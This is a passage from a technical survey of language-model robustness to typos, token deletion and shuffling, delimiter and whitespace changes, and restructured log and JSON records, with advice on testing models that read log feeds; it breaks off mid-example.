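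Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on school mathematics depended heavily on which errors were used. With 40% of words altered, it was 42.7% with errors from MulTypo, 36.2% with corrections taken from Wikipedia's edit history and 26.0% with unconstrained errors. Some of the Wikipedia edits are not typos, because they replace a word with one of a different meaning. Far fewer edits can lower accuracy if they are chosen to be harmful. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) searched for the typos most likely to cause a wrong answer, and changing a single character lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 38.6%.

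Instruction tuning seems to help models handle unusual token splits but not typos. Zheng and colleagues found that models without it produced garbled text when a request was split into single characters, while instruction-tuned versions answered fluently. In the MulTypo study, typos often lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models as much as those of untuned versions, or more. The two studies measured different things, but their results fit the view that unfamiliar tokens and wrong letters are separate problems.

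### Why identifiers and numbers are different

A reader can correct a misspelt word because ordinary language is redundant. There are 200 ways to replace one letter of `password` with another, and few if any give another English word. The surrounding sentence also helps. But of the 45 ways to replace one digit of port `50122`, 41 give another valid port number. A SHA-256 hash, a 64-digit code that identifies a file's contents, looks just as plausible after any one digit is changed. A reader could repair some errors in paths, such as `/dev/ptss/8`, but couldn't know that `/dev/pts/9` should have been `/dev/pts/8`.

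Zhu and colleagues tested this difference for numbers. In mathematics problems that the models had solved in clean form, a swap in a numeral made the answer wrong in 77% of cases, compared with 33% for other swaps. They point out that the altered numeral is still valid, so nothing in the text shows that it is wrong. However, a swap that turns 48 into 84 also changes the problem, so some answers marked wrong may have been right for the edited version. This makes the swap a label-changing edit rather than a fair test of robustness.

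The claim that tolerance of typos in prose doesn't carry over to log identifiers, paths or hashes is an inference, since none of these studies tested them. Zhuo and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues kept typos out of numerals, so their results provide little evidence about damaged values. Repetition can restore some redundancy. If an address appears correctly in 20 records and with one wrong digit in another, a model has some evidence of an error, although the odd record may instead come from a different machine.

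A model's ability to repair misspelled words could cause errors when it reads logs. If an account is called `jhon`, a model that changes the name to `john` has reported the wrong user. A test can include real values that look like misspellings, ask the model to extract them, and compare its answers with the originals character by character.

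## Deleting, replacing and reordering tokens

When developers rewrite a logging statement, they often add, drop or move whole words. A tester can simulate this by changing which tokens a record contains, or their order, without changing any spelling. The table shows such edits to the message from the failed OpenSSH login, `Failed password for lonvick from 192.0.2.7 port 50122 ssh2`. Each word counts as one token to keep the examples readable, although a tokenizer would split the address into several.

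| Edit | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent deletion | Delete each token with probability *p* | `Failed password lonvick from 192.0.2.7 50122 ssh2` |
| Field deletion | Delete a value and the word that labels it | `Failed password for lonvick from 192.0.2.7 ssh2` |
| Random replacement | With probability *p*, replace each token with a random one from the vocabulary | `Failed password for lonvick from 192.0.2.7 velvet 50122 ssh2` |
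| Synonym replacement | Replace selected words with synonyms | `Failed parole for lonvick from 192.0.2.7 port 50122 ssh2` |
| Window shuffle | Put a run of neighbouring tokens in random order | `Failed password from for lonvick 192.0.2.7 port 50122 ssh2` |
| Field reordering | Move each value together with its label | `Failed password from 192.0.2.7 port 50122 for lonvick ssh2` |
| Event reordering | Move whole records without changing them | The failed login appears after a later successful one |

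The odd synonym, `parole` for `password`, comes from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. WordNet groups the two because both can mean a secret word, but few readers of a log would understand `parole` that way. Synonyms therefore need the same checks as any other rewording.

Randomly shuffling the tokens in a window leaves one of them in its old place on average, whatever the window's size, and leaves a window of two unchanged half the time. A tester should draw a new order until the text changes, then record how many tokens moved.

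### Sorting tokens by importance

For a given question, a token is decisive if deleting it changes the right answer. It is informative if the right answer stays the same but the reader has less evidence for it, and redundant if it has no bearing on the answer.

| Token | Did the login succeed? | Which account was it? |
|---|---|---|
| `Failed` | Decisive | Redundant |
| `password` | Informative | Redundant |
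| `for` | Redundant | Informative |
| `lonvick` | Redundant | Decisive |
| `from 192.0.2.7 port 50122` | Redundant | Redundant |
| `ssh2` | Informative | Redundant |

In FreeBSD's copy of the OpenSSH source code, the first word of this message is `Accepted`, `Failed`, `Partial` or `Postponed`. If that word is deleted, the record could describe any of the four outcomes, so the right answer changes from "no" to "can't tell". If `ssh2`, the protocol version, is deleted instead, the answer is still "no".

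Deleting tokens uniformly at random mixes valid and invalid tests. If a tester makes 1,000 copies of the message and deletes each word with a probability of 10%, about 100 copies will lose `Failed`. A model that answers "no" every time will score 100% against the original label, while a model that correctly answers "can't tell" for those 100 copies will score 90%. If the question asks for the outcome, account, address and port, four words are decisive, and about 34% of the copies (1 − 0.9⁴) will lose at least one of them.

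Protecting the decisive tokens, as in the earlier procedure, prevents accidental changes to the correct label. A test can also delete these tokens on purpose to change the label, but the model then needs "can't tell" as a possible answer. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) runs a similar test on coding prompts by progressively deleting parts of them.

Tokens that are safe to delete one at a time may not be safe to delete together. Either `password` or `ssh2` suggests that the message is about a login, but with both deleted, `Failed for lonvick from 192.0.2.7 port 50122` could describe almost any failed request. If the header still contains `sshd`, the meaning remains clear.

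Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, found this effect in a different kind of text. They gave GPT-OSS-120B (2025) its own written reasoning on 30 competition mathematics problems, with ten attempts at each, and made it state the answer immediately. They then edited the reasoning or removed the question:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| Remove the question | 89.3% |
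| Shuffle the lines | 90.9% |
| Mask every letter | 96.0% |
| All three | 54.0% |

Each edit did little or no harm alone, but together they lowered accuracy by 37 points. Masking the digits reduced accuracy to zero, as expected, because the answers were whole numbers and masking hid them too. This doesn't mean that numbers generally matter more than words. In the failed login, the outcome depends on a word, and most of the digits are irrelevant.

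### Three kinds of order

The conditions under which order affects meaning differ for words in a message, labelled fields in a record and events in a sequence.

| What the tester moves | Order matters if | Order doesn't matter if |
|---|---|---|
| Words in a message | Two words could exchange roles | Each word fits only one role |
| Labelled fields in a record | Position also has a meaning, as in a ranked list | Every value keeps its unique label |
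| Events in a sequence | The question depends on what came first and nothing else shows it | Timestamps show the order, or the question doesn't depend on it |

Word order is often redundant because other clues provide the same information. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, trained a language model to put scrambled sentences back in order. It restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", in which only Sam can do the throwing. It restored 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John", about the same as guessing which name comes first.

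Log messages fall into the same two types. A reader of the scrambled failed-login message can still recognise the address by its form and guess that `lonvick` is the account. But in a Hadoop file system message such as `Receiving block 17 src: /192.0.2.7 dest: /192.0.2.8`, swapping the two addresses reverses the stated direction of the transfer, as in the earlier firewall example.

In *ContraLog*, Dietz, Klede and colleagues (2026) tested word order on logs from that file system, using a small anomaly detector of the same name that was trained only on normal logs. Moving eight words within a message raised the average anomaly score only from 0.0050 to 0.0082, while deleting a single crucial word could raise it noticeably. They explain that the combination of words is usually enough to identify a message in these logs. But the score measures how unusual a sequence looks, not whether the model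 identifies the source address correctly.

Labelled fields are simpler to reorder. In the JSON version of the failed `su root`, moving `"outcome":"failed"` to the end doesn't change what the record means. Each name has to move with its value, and the values inside a list should stay in order unless the tester knows their order is arbitrary.

The order of events often matters a great deal. Five failed logins followed by a successful one may mean that someone guessed a password, while the reverse order suggests something else. Timestamps can preserve the order through a shuffle, but the older syslog format records only whole seconds, so the order of the lines may be the only evidence of which event came first within a second. In the ContraLog experiments, moving a message raised the anomaly score less than removing it.

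Changing the order of the input can lower a model's accuracy even when the order carries no meaning. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) reports tests on logic problems whose conclusions don't depend on the order of the premises. Models available at the time generally did better when "If A then B" came before "If B then C", and changing the order could lower accuracy by more than 30%. In the experiment by Chen, Liao and colleagues, shuffling the lines hardly mattered for mathematics, probably because the reasoning already contained the answer. Connecting several log records to reach a conclusion is more like solving the logic problems.

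### Effects on outputs and internal states

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) compares six types of edit on 300 Wikipedia passages of at least 128 tokens. It covers four sizes of GPT-2 (2019) and two small Qwen2.5 models (2024), with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

It uses two measures of output. The first, output divergence, is the number of single-unit edits needed to turn one generated text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. It ranges from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones. The second is average surprisal, which was 3.92 for clean text. The table gives the results for the smallest GPT-2.

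| Edit | Divergence at 5% | Divergence at 30% | Surprisal at 5% | Surprisal at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.544 | 0.883 | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.514 | 0.796 | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.179 | 0.577 | 4.81 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.205 | 0.569 | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.130 | 0.421 | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| Shuffling in a window | 0.111 | 0.387 | 4.37 | 6.02 |

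At a 5% rate, replacing characters changed the output about five times as much as shuffling tokens did, but the same rate again damages different amounts of text. In a 128-token passage, character replacement at this rate changes about 25 characters, often in 25 different words, while shuffling affects a window of only about six tokens. Replacing 30% of tokens gave a divergence of 0.577, close to the 0.544 from replacing 5% of characters. Much of the difference between character replacement and shuffling may therefore come from how much text each one damaged.

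Random replacement and shuffling are easier to compare because they affect similar numbers of tokens. Shuffling did less harm at both rates, which suggests the model lost more from missing words than from misplaced ones. But shuffling confines the damage to one part of the passage, while replacement spreads it throughout. The effect of shuffling varied widely between passages, with a standard deviation of 0.145 at the 5% rate, larger than the mean effect.

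At 30%, random tokens and random words changed the output by almost the same amount, but random tokens raised surprisal much more. Part of that rise probably comes from the random tokens themselves, which no model could predict. Neither measure shows whether an answer is wrong, because the passages came without questions. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an output can stay similar overall while one important name, number or conclusion changes.

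The choice of replacement also matters. Chan and colleagues used a search method called HotFlip to find tokens that raised surprisal as much as possible, then put random tokens in the same positions for comparison. At the 5% rate, the chosen tokens gave a divergence of 0.24 to 0.26 across the six models, compared with 0.18 for the random ones. Random tokens therefore underestimate the worst case. They also poorly imitate a software update, in which a developer chooses a word that fits the message.

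Chan and colleagues compared GPT-2's internal states for clean and edited text, layer by layer. Character edits and typos changed the states most, while shuffling left them relatively similar. This ranking is uncertain because character edits can change the number of tokens. If an edit turns a one-token word into three tokens, every later word moves two positions, and the comparison pairs states from different words. Only random token replacement and shuffling kept the number of tokens the same.

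Shuffling a whole sentence has a larger effect. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how similarly two language models represent the same 750 sentences. The similarity score was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 when one model received a paraphrase and 0.22 when it received the words in scrambled order. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer, but its effect grew through the middle layers. The models seem to represent which words are present before combining them into a meaning that depends on order.

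Chan and colleagues also examined GPT-2's 144 attention heads, components that each weight the earlier tokens differently. When they shuffled 30% of the text, heads that normally attend to the previous token tended to spread their attention less than other heads (a correlation of −0.67), while heads that continue repeated sequences tended to spread it more (a correlation of 0.61).

The researchers then replaced the output of one head in the edited run with its output from the clean run. Heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to restored more of the model's predictions, with correlations of 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling. The correlation remained after they accounted for each head's layer and the size of its weights, but it doesn't prove that copying caused the recovery. They ran this analysis only on the smallest GPT-2, so the result may not hold for current models,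 which are far larger.

### Older experiments with shuffled sentences

Around 2020, several studies found that shuffling the words of a sentence often left a language model's answer unchanged. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which were released in 2018 and 2019. They took examples that the classifiers had labelled correctly and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. In five of six tasks, 76% to 89% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the sixth, which tested whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to chance.

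Some of this stability is reasonable. A film review that contains "thrilling" is probably positive in any word order. But Pham and colleagues also swapped two nouns, which often changes the meaning of a sentence. One question about whether smoking marijuana can cause lung cancer became "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" In the same five tasks, 86% to 98% of the answers stayed the same after these swaps.

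Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, studied whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They shuffled the words in each pair of sentences in 100 ways. For 98.7% of the pairs, RoBERTa labelled at least one shuffled version correctly, but random guessing among the three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. A more informative result is that when RoBERTa had labelled the original pair correctly, it also labelled 71% of the shuffled versions correctly.

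Sinha and colleagues gave two human experts a sample of shuffled pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. The experts labelled 58% and 38% of them correctly. Selecting pairs this way favours RoBERTa in the comparison. When the researchers trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled text, the share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98% to 33%, with no loss of accuracy on normal sentences. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) describes a similar method that adds an "invalid" label for shuffled input.

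Later studies disputed the idea that models ignore word order. A follow-up to Sinha and colleagues' work had trained RoBERTa models on shuffled sentences and found that they did almost as well as normal ones on common tests. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) found that these models still had some information about the original order. This was partly because the follow-up had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them, so the pieces of each word stayed in sequence. The models trained on shuffled text scored 3.3 points lower than the normal model on the original tests, but 8.1 points lower on a set that depended more on context, which included working out who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him".

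Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy suggest that models tolerate shuffling when the original order is easy to recover. In their tests of RoBERTa, ease of recovery explained little for film reviews, where the answer almost never changed, but more for questions about a passage. The evidence for an average effect across tasks is weak because the uncertainty interval included zero.

Chen, Liao and colleagues repeated the shuffling with three models from 2025, but shuffled the models' own reasoning. The table compares results on mathematics problems, which have whole-number answers, with results on programming problems, which require a working program.

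| Task | Model | Original order | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled | Tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OLMo 3.1 32B | 78.0% | 78.0% | 77.7% | 1.3% |
| Mathematics | GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% | 90.9% | 62.2% | 3.3% |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 16.3% |
| Programming | OLMo 3.1 32B | 55.9% | 46.3% | 0.3% | 12.8% |
| Programming | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.3% | 43.4% | 31.1% | 27.5% |
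| Programming | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.5% | 61.0% | 27.2% | 20.8% |

A model can find a number among shuffled words, but to write a program it has to put many parts in the right order. By analogy, a model might extract an address from a scrambled log message but fail to reconstruct the sequence of events.

The large difference between shuffling words and shuffling tokens probably arises because a "word" here was anything between two spaces. An expression such as `9*21+7` stays intact when words are shuffled, but breaks apart when tokens are shuffled. An IP address such as `192.0.2.7` would also break apart, and its parts could form a different address. Shuffling the words before the tokenizer splits them tests word order without changing these values.

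## Changed whitespace, separators and delimiters

A new logging tool can keep every word and value in a record and change only the characters between them. Here are six edits of this kind to a record whose fields are separated by vertical bars (pipes). The arrow stands for a tab, and `␍` for a carriage return, an invisible character that Windows adds at the end of each line and Linux doesn't.

```
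original                web01|su|user: lonvick|failed
doubled space           web01|su|user:  lonvick|failed
tab for a space         web01|su|user:→lonvick|failed
comma for a pipe        web01,su,user: lonvick,failed
removed colon           web01|su|user lonvick|failed
extra quotation marks   "web01"|"su"|"user: lonvick"|"failed"
changed line ending     web01|su|user: lonvick|failed␍
```

The pipe is a delimiter, which marks where one field ends and the next begins. The colon is a separator between a name and its value. All seven lines mean the same to a person. But a program that expects Linux line endings would read the last value in the last line as `failed` plus an invisible character, so a search for exactly `failed` would miss it.

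### When the edit changes the record

Some edits of this kind do change the meaning. A delimiter may also occur inside a value, as the comma does here:

```
web01|su|session closed, user lonvick|ok
```

If a tester replaces every pipe with a comma, the comma already in the message splits it in two, so the record has five fields instead of four and the result field contains `user lonvick`. CSV avoids this by putting quotation marks around the whole message. The parser round trip described earlier would reveal missing quotation marks.

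Indentation can also carry structure. In YAML, a common format for configuration files, the spaces at the start of a line show which setting belongs to which:

```
ssh:
  root_login:
    logged: true
  enabled: false
```

Doubling every space preserves the YAML file's structure because the indentation levels stay distinct. Reducing each run of spaces to one puts the last three lines on the same level, so `logged` becomes a setting of `ssh`, and the file no longer specifies whether the system logs root logins. Replacing the indentation with tabs makes the file invalid because YAML doesn't allow tabs for indentation.

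### The search for the best and worst format

Systematic testing of harmless format changes goes back to Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), who argued in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that researchers should report a range of scores across formats instead of a single score. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates plausible formats for the same task. One simple format is:

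```
Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>
```

The grammar keeps the names `Passage` and `Answer`. It varies their capitalisation, the separator after each name, the characters between the two fields and the numbering of any answer options. Further rules keep the formats natural. For instance, if both fields are on one line, the separators can't contain a line break. The solved examples in the prompt change format together with the question.

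The researchers call the range of accuracy across formats the spread. Measuring it in full is expensive, since 320 formats and 2,500 questions would take 800,000 runs. Their program, FormatSpread, concentrates on the formats most likely to be best or worst. For each format *i*, it counts the questions tested so far, *Nᵢ*, and the right answers, *Sᵢ*. Before each batch it draws a plausible accuracy for every format from the distribution

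Beta(*α* + *Sᵢ*, *β* + *Nᵢ* − *Sᵢ*),

where *α* and *β* express what the researchers expected before the test. The program then tests the format with the highest draw on new questions. Formats with few results still get a chance because their draws vary widely. Halfway through the budget, the program switches to the lowest draw to find the worst format. With 5% of the 800,000 runs, it estimated the spread to within 2 points.

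Sclar and colleagues tested Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5, all from 2022 and 2023, on 53 tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the spread for Llama 2 13B reached 76 points. With 320 formats, the median spread was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for Llama 2 70B, though the study scored the two models differently. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate the spread.

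Some of the largest effects came from adding or removing a colon or a space. In a task that sorted passages into four types of stereotype, removing the colons after `passage` and `answer` raised accuracy from 4.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, to 82.6%. Adding a space after a double colon raised accuracy in another task from 7.6% to 63.8%, and removing one in a third task raised it from 41.8% to 61.6%.

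These are selected examples, and most single changes had much smaller effects. The share of single changes that moved accuracy by at least 5 points depended on the scoring method. It was 11% when the score came from comparing the probabilities of the valid answers, and 24% when the output had to begin with the exact answer. Hua and colleagues later attributed much of the reported sensitivity to prompts to these two scoring methods.

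The direction of an effect was hard to predict. When the researchers made two single changes in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as often as it would if the three scores were in random order. A tester therefore can't work out the effect of a combined edit from the effects of the separate changes. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B beat the other by at least 2 points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model won by at least 2 points with a different format.

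The separator had more influence than some other features. With Llama 2 7B, the choice of separator alone produced clearly different ranges of accuracy in 22% of tasks, while capitalisation never did.

### One character between examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the delimiter between the solved examples in a prompt. They tried a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. Each symbol replaced the line break, so with `#`, the next example began on the same line. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, for five models from 2024.

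| Model | Line break | Comma | Pipe | Best | Worst | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% | 41.2% | 40.2% | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (ampersand) | 18.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.0% | 45.3% | 41.7% | 60.2% (exclamation mark) | 30.8% (question mark) | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.5% | 54.8% | 42.6% | 65.0% (exclamation mark) | 40.1% (dollar sign) | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.1% | 73.0% | 75.3% | 80.2% (exclamation mark) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 |
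| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 69.3% | 75.9% | 78.6% (at sign) | 33.0% (question mark) | 45.6 |

The abstract gives a variation of 23%, close to Qwen's result, but the spread was larger for Gemma and GPT-4o. Most of GPT-4o's spread comes from two delimiters, the question mark and the colon. With the other 28, its accuracy stayed between 61.0% and 78.6%. Changing a comma to a pipe lowered Qwen's accuracy by 12 points but raised GPT-4o's by nearly 7.

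The size of the effect also depended on the test. Among the four open-weight models, the spread was 2 to 10 points on ARC-Challenge, a science test, but 5 to 40 points on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Llama 3.1 70B was slightly more stable than the 8B model on MMLU, but less stable on CommonsenseQA.

In Su and colleagues' full MMLU results for the three smaller models, Qwen leads with 25 of the delimiters and Gemma with the other five, but Llama 3.1 8B never leads. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the choice of delimiter can put any model in the lead.

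To look for a mechanism, they gave Llama 3.1 8B a lookup task in which it had to find a key among the examples and return the matching value. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter. The score for the model's focus on the right key was 25% higher when the examples were separated by line breaks instead of spaces. They interpret this as evidence that the delimiter directs the model's attention to the relevant example. But they calculated the score by feature ablation, which removes part of the input and measures how the output changes. The higher score shows that the right key had more influence on the answer, but it doesn't show that a change in attention caused the improvement.

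### Two attempted remedies

Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on data with randomly varied delimiters. The model then scored between 54.3% and 56.5% on MMLU across the 30 delimiters, compared with 57.0% to 58.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Random delimiters lowered the scores slightly and didn't narrow the spread, but the spread after ordinary fine-tuning was only about 1 point, which left little room for improvement. The researchers suspect the method failed because the training data had no solved examples separated by delimiters. A fairer test would include such examples in the training data and use a model that is still sensitive to delimiters after ordinary fine-tuning.

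The other remedy was a line at the start of the prompt that named the delimiter. It raised average accuracy for all three models tested, but the full results show a mixed effect on the spread:

| Test | Model | Average accuracy | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8% → 42.7% | 18.3 → 17.5 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B | 49.7% → 63.9% | 25.0 → 15.7 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% → 76.5% | 16.1 → 16.5 |
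| CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% → 57.8% | 29.1 → 46.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 81.7% → 83.1% | 5.1 → 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 52.2% → 77.8% | 40.0 → 17.9 |

On CommonsenseQA, the new line also introduced the text as multiple-choice questions with answers, which may account for some of the gain. The MMLU prompts already had an introductory line, so the MMLU results are better evidence for the effect of naming the delimiter.

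### Why another study found no significant effect

*PROMPTPRISM* (Jeoung, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of changing the delimiters between parts of a prompt, such as the instructions, examples and question. The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 3B (both 2024) on one text-generation task. Outputs were scored from 0 to 100 with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an output shares with a reference text.

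| Delimiter | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Blank line | 56.5 | 47.2 |
| Line of number signs | 51.3 | 43.8 |
| Line break | 52.3 | 43.5 |
| Tab | 57.1 | 33.5 |
| Spaces | 54.5 | 39.8 |

None of the differences were statistically significant, and Jeoung and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to changes of delimiter. But Llama's score fell by 29% with tabs, and the test was too small to rule out an effect of that size. It used five prompts with ten items each, whereas MMLU has about 14,000 questions. If the reported standard deviations describe the variation between prompts, Llama's score difference between any two delimiters is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction.

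The tasks and scoring differ too. ROUGE-L gives partial credit for similar wording, whereas a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. For the open-weight models, Su and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers, a method that can exaggerate small changes. For GPT-4o, they used a program to search the model's written answers for a letter. They had to replace the original program because it misread the answers, and any answer the new one couldn't parse would also have lowered the score.

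The boundaries between parts of the prompt may also have been clearer in *PROMPTPRISM*. Its published code keeps a pair of tags around each part by default. If the experiment kept them, the model could identify the parts whatever the delimiter was.

*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. It changed the letters in questions, the answer choices and the output instructions, but not whitespace or delimiters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.0% on MMLU without solved examples, compared with only 52.0% in Su and colleagues' test with examples and the best delimiter. The set-ups differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that the examples in Su and colleagues' test confused the model even in their best format. The delimiter may matter less in a prompt that the model handles well.

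In *LANTERN*, typos in half the words of each question lowered the same model's score to 60.9%, a smaller drop than changing a line break to an ampersand caused in the other study. Replacing the correct choice with "None of these" lowered the score to 14.8%, but that edit also changes the reasoning a question requires.

One *LANTERN* result also shows why a test needs a reliable clean score. Gemma 2 2B scored 7.4% on clean questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten choices, and 22.2% when 10% of the words had typos. Kodavali and Singh count this as robustness, but the clean score is below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, which more likely points to a fault in the clean run.

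### Changing one separator at a time

*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model, Qwen3-8B (2025), on assigning ordered labels, such as 1 for "very negative" to 5 for "very positive", to reviews and social media posts. In the standard format, a colon and a space follow the names `Sentence` and `Label`, and each field has its own line. The researchers changed one of these features at a time, in both the examples and the question.

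The table shows the average change in accuracy from the standard format, where accuracy was 55.6%. The last column shows the change in the share of answers that differed when the examples ran from the highest label to the lowest instead of in random order. In the standard format, that share was 26.1%.

| Edit | Accuracy, in points (standard deviation) | Answers that depend on example order, in points |
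|---|---|---|
| Remove the colon, keep the space | −5.5 (6.9) | +11.2 |
| Tab instead of colon and space | −4.4 (8.8) | +15.6 |
| Both fields on one line | −7.9 (8.5) | +15.6 |
| Tab before the second field | −3.2 (2.8) | +3.1 |

The average effects are moderate, and most of the standard deviations are larger than the drops, so the results varied considerably between datasets and sets of examples. The last column shows that the model depended more on an irrelevant feature of the prompt when the separator was less familiar, a problem that accuracy alone would not reveal.

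Wang and colleagues also tested ten commercial and open-weight models, including GPT-5.4 (2026) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). Reversing the label numbers or rearranging the examples changed between 8.5% and 61.5% of the models' answers. The study did not test separators on these models, so it does not show how much a missing colon affects them.

### Testing a data feed

These studies edited the prompt template, the solved examples or the wording of a question. None of them changed the delimiters inside a log record or a table row. The closest are the tests by Sclar and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, because a line such as `Label: 3` resembles a field in a record. But in both, the examples and the question changed format together. When a real feed changes, the prompt stays as the engineer wrote it, so its examples still show the old format. A test should therefore vary the two separately:

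| Examples in the prompt | Record | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Old format | Old format | Before the change |
| Old format | New format | After the change, before anyone updates the prompt |
| New format | New format | After the engineer updates the prompt |
| New format | Old format | Some machines still send the old format |

The tester should choose delimiters that logging tools use, such as commas, tabs, semicolons and pipes. A question mark between records caused some of the largest drops in the MMLU tests, but a software update is unlikely to introduce one. The tester should also check that any extra spaces reach the model.

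The test records should include field boundaries that are hard to parse, such as empty fields and values that contain the new delimiter. The test should ask for every field by name, because a model that overlooks the empty user field in `web01||su` may report `su` as the user but still answer "Did the login succeed?" correctly.

If the prompt says that commas separate the fields and the feed switches to pipes, the prompt is now wrong. Running the new records with the old description of the delimiter, a corrected one and none shows whether an outdated description does more harm than leaving it out.

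## Renamed fields, reordered columns and changed data formats

The names, order and grouping of fields show which value is which. A structural edit changes these features but keeps the facts, and a single software update can make several such edits at once. Here four of them follow one another in a record of a failed login:

```
original  {"user_name":"lonvick","login_time":"2003-10-11T22:14:15Z","outcome":"failed"}
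renamed   {"userName":"lonvick","loginTime":"2003-10-11T22:14:15Z","outcome":"failed"}
new date  {"userName":"lonvick","loginTime":"11 Oct 2003, 10:14:15 PM UTC","outcome":"failed"}
nested    {"login":{"userName":"lonvick","loginTime":"11 Oct 2003, 10:14:15 PM UTC"},"outcome":"failed"}
wrapped   {"status":"success","data":{"login":{"userName":"lonvick","loginTime":"11 Oct 2003, 10:14:15 PM UTC"},"outcome":"failed"}}
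```

All five lines record the same login. But the last one starts with a status of `success`, which means only that the tool found the record. A model that mistakes this for the login result will give the wrong answer.

### When a structural edit is reversible

An edit is reversible if a reader can rebuild the original record from the edited one. Let *k* be whatever else the reader has, such as the tool's documentation. The edit *t* is reversible if some procedure *r* satisfies

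*r*(*t*(*x*), *k*) = *x* for every record *x* in the feed.

A reversible edit doesn't change the correct answer to any question about the record's content. The *k* matters because a tester often knows more than the model, as in the earlier example of a CSV file without its column names.

An irreversible edit can still preserve the label for a particular question. For example, the earlier conversion removed the year from a record but kept the outcome, so the label for a question about the outcome stays the same.

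| Edit | Reversible if | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rename keys | Each field gets its own new name with the same meaning | `source_ip` and `dest_ip` both become `ip` |
| Change date or number formats | The new form keeps the precision, time zone and unit | `14:00:37` becomes `2:00 PM` |
| Flatten nested fields | Each combined name is unique | `user` → `name_id` and `user_name` → `id` both become `user_name_id` |
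| Wrap a response | The original stays intact inside the wrapper | The wrapper's `status` overwrites the record's own |
| Reorder columns | Each value moves with its header | The file has no headers |
| Turn columns into rows | Each item has one value per column name | Two readings for the same machine and month get merged |
| Split a table | A unique, non-empty key links the parts | Two accounts share the name that links the tables |
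| Convert JSON to CSV | The reader can still tell the types of value apart | Missing values and empty text both become an empty cell |

The hard part of testing renamed keys is deciding whether the old and new names mean the same thing. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count two names as synonyms if they could head separate columns in the same table. By this test, "supplier" and "service provider" aren't synonyms.

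Renaming the values themselves is riskier. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked models to repair errors in tables after replacing the names of the people or things in them. This removed some of the information needed for the repairs, such as the link between a film and its identifier.

The scoring program also has to accept the new names. *ALIAS* (2026), a study of models that write formal specifications of software, reports that renaming lowered Claude Opus 4.8's correctness by about a third. But the grader matched names, so part of the drop was due to the grader rather than the model.

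### Reformatted tool responses

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. They used the 165 validation questions from GAIA, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Earlier researchers had checked the airline tasks for errors.

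The edits combined new key names, new date and time styles and a wrapper around the response. A flight record in τ-bench changed like this:

```
before  {"flight_number":"HAL123","scheduled_departure_time_est":"14:00:00","status":"confirmed"}
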